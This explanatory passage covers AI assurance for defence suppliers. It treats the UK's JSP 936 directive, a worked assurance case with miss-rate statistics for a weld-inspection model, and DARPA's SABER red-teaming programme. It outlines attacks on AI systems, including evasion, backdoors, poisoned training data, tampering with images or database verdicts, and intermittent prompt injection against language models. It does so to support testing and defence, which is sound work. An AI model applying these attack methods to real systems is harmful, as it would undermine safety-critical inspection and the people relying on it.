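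Every major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. UK Defence Journal reports that all have done so. Each organisation's board must send a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior officials. When a system moves from development into use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk.

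| | US framework | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Directive for ministry staff |
| Who is accountable | Each organisation decides | A senior officer in each major organisation, with others responsible for parts of the work |
| Acceptable performance | The developer sets criteria, with guidance from its organisation | Clear targets, with confidence that matches the risk of failure |
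| Suppliers | No separate duties | Must show competence and support their safety arguments with evidence |
| After an update | Reassess after major changes | Test both old and new behaviour |

The level of approval required depends on an ethical risk rating. The most serious cases go to the second permanent under secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers, while moderate and minor ones can be approved within the organisation. Teams calculate the rating on the assumption that their safeguards work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards may therefore underrate the risk and avoid the senior review that could have corrected the error.

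Ministry teams must require suppliers to show that they have the people, processes and experience for the job. A supplier that uses outside software must make a compelling case that the software does not undermine confidence in the product. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre as an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

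JSP 936 applies where the ministry's requirements lead to the use of AI. A shipyard that uses a model to inspect its welds on its own initiative would probably fall outside it, as the machine shop's inspection model falls outside Section 1513. The shipyard could still build an assurance case voluntarily, or because a prime contractor asked for one.

### A case for a model that inspects welds

Suppose a subcontractor welds steel sections for a naval ship and X-rays every weld. A model passes each weld or refers it to an inspector. The yard claims that, under stated conditions, the model misses fewer than 1% of critical defects.

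Nobody can prove this claim wrong until the yard defines its terms. A critical defect might be a crack or unfused gap at least 3 mm long. The conditions might be one grade of steel, plates 10 to 20 mm thick, one welding process and one type of X-ray machine at fixed settings. The yard then divides the claim into five sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the images represent the yard's welds and have correct labels | Records of each image's origin, and sample welds that the yard has cut open | All the defects came from one welder |
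| **Accuracy:** the model misses fewer than 1% of critical defects and refers at most 5% of sound welds | A test on at least 300 defective welds and several thousand sound ones | The developers had seen the test images |
| **Security:** nobody has tampered with the model, the images or the results | File signatures, access logs, data checks and a report from a team that tried to attack the system | Several employees share an administrator password |
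| **Human use:** staff keep to the stated conditions and act on warnings | Training records, and a trial in which inspectors handle referred welds | Inspectors clear referrals within seconds |
| **Monitoring:** the yard will notice if the model gets worse | Regular checks of passed welds by another method | Nobody has the authority to stop the station |

The accuracy test provides the figure, and the other four sub-claims give reasons to rely on it in the yard. For example, if the data is unrepresentative, the model may pass its test and still miss many of the yard's cracks.

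The limit on referrals is necessary because a model could otherwise catch every defect by referring every weld. Inspectors' responses to warnings can matter more than a one-point improvement in the model's detection rate. If the model catches 99% of critical defects but inspectors wrongly dismiss 5% of its correct warnings, only about 94% of the defects lead to a repair.

The yard also has to justify the 1%. JSP 936 suggests comparing the AI with whatever it replaces. If the yard's inspectors miss 3% of critical defects, 1% is an improvement. But few yards will know their inspectors' miss rate until they measure it on the same welds.

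### Why 300 defective welds support about 1%

Suppose the model catches every defect in the test. Its true miss rate, p, could still be above zero, because the test may have been lucky. If the model misses each defect with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives

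n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model is tested on 300 defective welds and misses none, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 0.99%. A model that missed 1% of defects would have a 4.9% chance of passing this test. Sound welds do not count towards the 300, because they contain no defects to miss.

A single miss changes the number of welds the yard needs.

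| Misses in the test | Defective welds needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The yard has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it tests 299 welds first and adds 174 more only after a miss, a model with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

The test can also reject a good model. A model that misses 0.5% of defects, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 welds without a miss. A larger test that allows a few misses is more likely to pass such a model, but it costs more.

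Defective welds may be hard to find. If one weld in 500 has a critical defect, the yard would have to examine about 150,000 welds by another method to find 300 with such defects. It will probably make defective welds on purpose instead, and must then explain in its argument why these resemble the ones that occur by accident.

The 300 tests must also be independent. If the yard takes ten images of each of 30 defective welds, it has 300 images, but the model may get all ten images of a weld right for the same reason. In the worst case, the yard has only 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

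### When the test result stops applying

The calculation assumes that future defects come from the same mix as the tested ones. The old result may no longer apply if the yard starts to weld thicker plates, an X-ray detector wears out, or the mix changes. Suppose 290 of the 300 test defects were in thick plates and ten were in thin ones. The upper bound on the miss rate is then about 1% for thick plates but 26% for thin ones. The yard needs a new test if its next contract is mostly for thin plates.

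An attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that defects occur by chance. If a model that inspects welds misses 0.5% of critical defects, about one in 200 will get past it in a yard without saboteurs. A saboteur who has found a defect that the model misses can try to reproduce it in every weld, and the miss rate for those welds could approach 100%. Evasion attacks and backdoors work the same way, because the attacker chooses the altered image or trigger.

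*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) argues that validating a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. A larger random sample would not provide that evidence either, so the yard needs people who try to make the system fail.

### Red teaming and the SABER programme

A red team imitates an attacker, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The Pentagon has long used red teams against computer networks. DARPA, its advanced research agency, is now trying to develop a repeatable method for red-teaming AI systems used on the battlefield.

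DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, argues that most earlier attacks took place in controlled settings. Researchers often had the model's weights and could alter its input exactly as they liked. DARPA treats their results as an upper bound on what attackers could achieve and wants to know how close attackers would come to it in practice. A printed pattern that fools a camera indoors may fail outdoors because of glare, rain or the viewing angle.

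SABER has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle driving to a destination. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment to provide a baseline. The organisers then add new methods, which can combine physical objects, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and calculated attacks on the model.

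The red team starts without passwords, model weights or prepared backdoors. DARPA's SABER *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the team will receive varying amounts of information about the systems, so the organisers can study how much difference access makes. The team may break into a computer to change the model's weights, but interfering directly with the steering is out of scope because that would not test the AI.

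Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness in slides from the launch event:

R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

- **P** is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance.
- **T** and **C** are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale.
- **θP**, **θT** and **θC** are weights that add up to one and reflect the importance of each factor.

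Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 12 km/h, so P is 0.6. If T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1 / 0.525, or about 1.9. If a later attack cuts the speed to 8 km/h and lowers T to 0.4 and C to 0.3, R rises to about 2.7, an improvement of 40%, which is DARPA's goal for the last experiment. The score measures progress in attacking and does not show whether the vehicle has become safer.

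For the drone, the slides list the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack. Taken literally, this would give the red team a lower score for a more effective attack. The formula makes sense only if it uses the success rate in both places.

No SABER results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million one in May. Under the original plan, which allowed four months of preparation, the ground vehicle exercise would last until about the end of February 2027 if the programme started in February 2026.

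DARPA had earlier work to build on. *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial* (Cooper, 2024) describes a late 2023 exercise in which Australian scientists simulated electronic attacks on British and American robotic vehicles.

SABER's approach would suit the shipyard, although SABER does not cover factory inspection or language models. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", including sensors, data links and the systems that train it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also criticises AI red teams for concentrating on flaws in individual models and overlooking the systems around them. At the yard, a red team could try to replace an X-ray image before the model reads it, or change "refer" to "pass" in the database afterwards. It could also add false images to the next training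 set. In a similar example from DARPA, poisoned data makes a model fail in one environment while it still performs well on the test range.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that a particular team did not find one with the tools, knowledge and time it had. If the yard's red team had no access to the model, its failure is little evidence of whether an employee with access could succeed.

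The yard also cannot apply the 3/n rule to attacks. Suppose a vendor reports that 300 attacks failed and concludes that fewer than 1% would succeed. If all 300 were variations on one method, they are closer to one test than to 300. They also aren't a random sample of future attacks, because an attacker who learns that one method fails will design another, as in the engine study by Arunkumar and colleagues.

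A red team's failure to find weaknesses is more informative when the team knew the defences, had the model and had enough time to adapt. The yard could also test the red team by planting ten weaknesses, such as a backdoor and an unprotected database account, in a copy of the system without telling the team where they are. If the team finds nine, its failure to find others in the real system is moderately reassuring, but if it finds only two, the yard should hire a different team.

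Systems that use language models need repeated testing because the same input can produce different outputs. *AVISE* (2026) cites a finding that most security testing frameworks for these models treat each run as an isolated event, although testers should combine results from many runs. An injected instruction that works 1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

Some attacks are difficult to rehearse. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government-led red team exercises at major AI companies, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to test for poisoned data in a model's initial training. A contractor that builds on one of these companies' models should state this gap in its assurance case instead of citing a red team report that does not address it.

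### When the conclusion comes first

Critics of assurance cases object that the people who write them usually want to sell or use the system. These writers may collect evidence that supports the claim, leave out the rest, and produce a long document that nobody reads critically.

In 2006, a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently led work on a safety case for the fleet, but the case failed to address the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who conducted the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the case largely as a paperwork exercise.

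The best reply is independent challenge. A reviewer should start by listing the ways the claim could be false, and should have separate test welds and the authority to reject the case. JSP 936 provides for some of this. It requires independent verification data, which a separate team uses, and recommends an independent ethics check for large or risky projects. The American framework is weaker here because it requires the system's developers to establish the criteria and protocols for review.

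It is hard for a reviewer to be independent if the vendor chooses and pays them. The prime contractor could choose the reviewer instead and charge the vendor, but the prime may also want a quick approval. Unlike a folder of certificates, an assurance case at least gives an outsider a specific claim to challenge.

### Models that change after approval

An assurance case describes one version of a system, so it can go out of date like a CMMC certificate. In *Trust in code*, the information security consultant Hannan-Jones (2026) calls for defence suppliers to replace periodic audits with continuous checks on the origin and authorisation of every change, including model retraining.

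Such checks can show that a new model came from the right company, but not that it still finds cracks. The yard therefore needs triggers for retesting. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when somebody identifies a possible new risk. At the yard, triggers could include new model weights, a different X-ray detector, a new grade of steel, and any critical defect that the model missed. JSP 936 requires tests of existing as well as new behaviour, because training a model on new examples can make it perform worse on old ones.

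Full retesting is expensive. If the vendor updates the model every month and the yard tests each update on 300 fresh defective welds, the yard needs 3,600 a year. It could reuse old welds, but developers who see the results will gradually adapt the model to them, and the test will become too easy. The yard could spend less by accepting two updates a year, testing both fully, and using the old welds only for a quick check after small software changes that don't change the model.

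Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad model will pass. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and the yard tests each on 300 fresh defects. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The yard should record the failed versions as well as the successful one, and the reviewer should ask to see those records.

### Vendors who withhold details

Vendors often do not disclose training data, weights or test methods, either to protect trade secrets or because they do not have the information. These gaps affect some sub-claims more than others. The yard can measure accuracy on its own welds without knowing how the model works, but it can do much less to rule out poisoned training data without knowing where the data came from.

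Access has to be in the contract, because a vendor has little reason to grant it after the sale. JSP 936 recommends that contracts consider access to data and algorithms as well as models. The yard would also want a fixed model version, notice of changes and permission to attack a test copy. If the vendor fears leaks, an independent laboratory could examine the material under a confidentiality agreement and report only its findings.

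If the vendor still refuses, the yard can narrow its claim to say that the model passed the accuracy test but that nobody has verified its training data. It could also have an inspector examine every critical weld. Under JSP 936, the ministry's staff must not adopt AI for a task if the difficulty of assuring the system creates too much risk.
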